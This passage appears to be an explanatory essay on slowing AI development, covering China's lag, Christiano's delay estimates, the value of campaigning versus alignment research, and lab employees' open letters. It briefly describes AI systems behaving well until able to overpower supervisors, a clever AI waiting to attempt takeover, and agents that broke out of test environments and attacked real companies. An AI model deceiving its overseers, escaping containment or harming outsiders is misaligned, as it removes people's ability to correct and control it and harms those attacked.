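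If every American lab stopped and Chinese labs kept their pace, transformative AI could be delayed by no more than the time Chinese labs lag behind American ones. Early 2025 estimates of that lag ranged from 3 to 12 months, and the best Chinese models released since then are still some months behind the best American ones.

If American labs slowed down, China could take longer to catch up than its current lag suggests. Chinese labs have learned a great deal from American papers and products, which would stop coming, and they are short of chips. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, which is in Tennessee. Export controls on chips therefore allow a longer American slowdown before China catches up. Amodei wants both the controls and a slowdown, along with talks with China on safety, although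 the controls might make China less willing to agree to anything. The two governments have set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, but that is much less than an agreement to slow down.

Even the American labs would struggle to coordinate without help, because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. One of the OpenAI employees who signed the July letter mentioned this problem, and Amodei says some useful forms of coordination would need government support.

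### How much delay did Christiano expect?

In a written conversation on 11 December 2022, less than two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Christiano estimated how long concern about AI's risks would delay it. He guessed three to six months if the risks looked significant but subtle, and one to two years in his median "doomy" case, meaning a typical case among those where AI really is very dangerous. He thought institutions, politics and social pressures would make a longer delay difficult.

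His guesses cover everything people do because they are worried, including what labs do for their own reasons, so they don't measure what campaigners can add. They also depend on the evidence he expected, which was tests showing AI systems behaving well until they could overpower their supervisors, and perhaps some failed takeover attempts in the real world. He believed this would convince the leading labs. The other participant doubted this, because a clever enough AI would wait until it could succeed.

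The evidence of danger so far fits Christiano's expectations fairly well, but the delay has been shorter than he expected. Agents have broken out of test environments and attacked real companies, and more than a thousand lab employees have said publicly that they are worried. Yet the resulting pauses have probably delayed AI by only days. Lifland expects that Amodei's waiting period would add two to five months if it became law, which would bring the total close to the bottom of Christiano's range. Christiano may still be right, because he expects most of the delay to come after AI has become more dangerous than it is now.

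The value of campaigning for such a law depends mainly on which months it adds. Suppose 500 people could spend a year either campaigning for it or doing alignment research, and that their research would add 0.001 points each, as in the earlier illustrations, or 0.5 points in total. A two-month delay at 0.1 points a month would add only 0.2 points, so research would be better even if the campaign were certain to succeed. If the two months came in the most valuable part of the final pause, they would add about 4.2 points, and campaigning would be better if it raised the law's chance of passing by more than 12 percentage points. A waiting period that applies when AI is improving itself is much more likely to add late months than a pause in 2023 would have been.

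### Can people campaign against the labs and work in them?

The signatures on the July letter give some support to the blogger's worry about shame. One count found that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed soon after the letter appeared, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind. These figures are rough, because the staff totals came from LinkedIn and included people who don't do research. If a campaign persuaded every signer to resign, Anthropic would lose about five times as large a share of its staff as DeepMind. Mowshowitz noticed that SpaceX, which now owns Musk's lab xAI, was conspicuously missing from the list.

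A law avoids this problem because it applies to careless labs too. A campaign aimed at the least careful lab also avoids it, though that lab may not care about the pressure. Slowing the whole industry therefore requires influencing companies that don't share the campaigners' fears, and usually only governments can do that.

People inside the labs can be slow to help. In 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic complained in an open letter that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising their concerns with anyone but the companies. Six signed anonymously, The Hill reported.

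Informal pressure can have the same effect. A safety researcher at one lab said that employees who made alarming statements on podcasts would probably lose permission to give interviews, and that senior managers might come to see safety researchers in general as troublemakers. He preferred to argue inside the company, where he thought he could change more. A former OpenAI employee once held the same view, but came to think that quiet influence achieves little in the long run and may strengthen the taboo on speaking publicly. He remembered being afraid to speak publicly even when he hardly cared whether he kept his job.

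A campaigner in the same discussion thought silence was actively harmful, because politicians who hear cheerful alignment researchers conclude that scientists have the problem under control. He argued that policymakers would take notice if all alignment researchers resigned in protest. The lab researcher doubted that resignations would matter so much, because companies could present ordinary work on making models obedient as alignment research, and most of the people doing that work would stay.

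He also said he would be pretty shocked if more than 50 lab employees publicly asked the world to shut down every lab, including their own. The letter doesn't ask for a shutdown, so its 1,224 signatures don't prove him wrong. They do show that employees will speak in large numbers when the request is mild and their employers approve. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter, which gave campaigners powerful allies, but Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording.

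The two groups help each other most with evidence and enforcement. Outsiders knew so much about the escaped agents largely because OpenAI published reports on them, and a campaign based on such facts would be less likely to attract investors than one that emphasized how powerful AI will be. A lab that wants to slow down needs a law that slows its rivals too, and campaigners are better placed to ask for one than a company, which might be accused of protecting its lead. Someone also has to check that labs obey the law. Amodei has promised outside evaluators, such as METR, employee-like access to verify whether Anthropic keeps its commitments, and he wants governments to require the same of every frontier lab.
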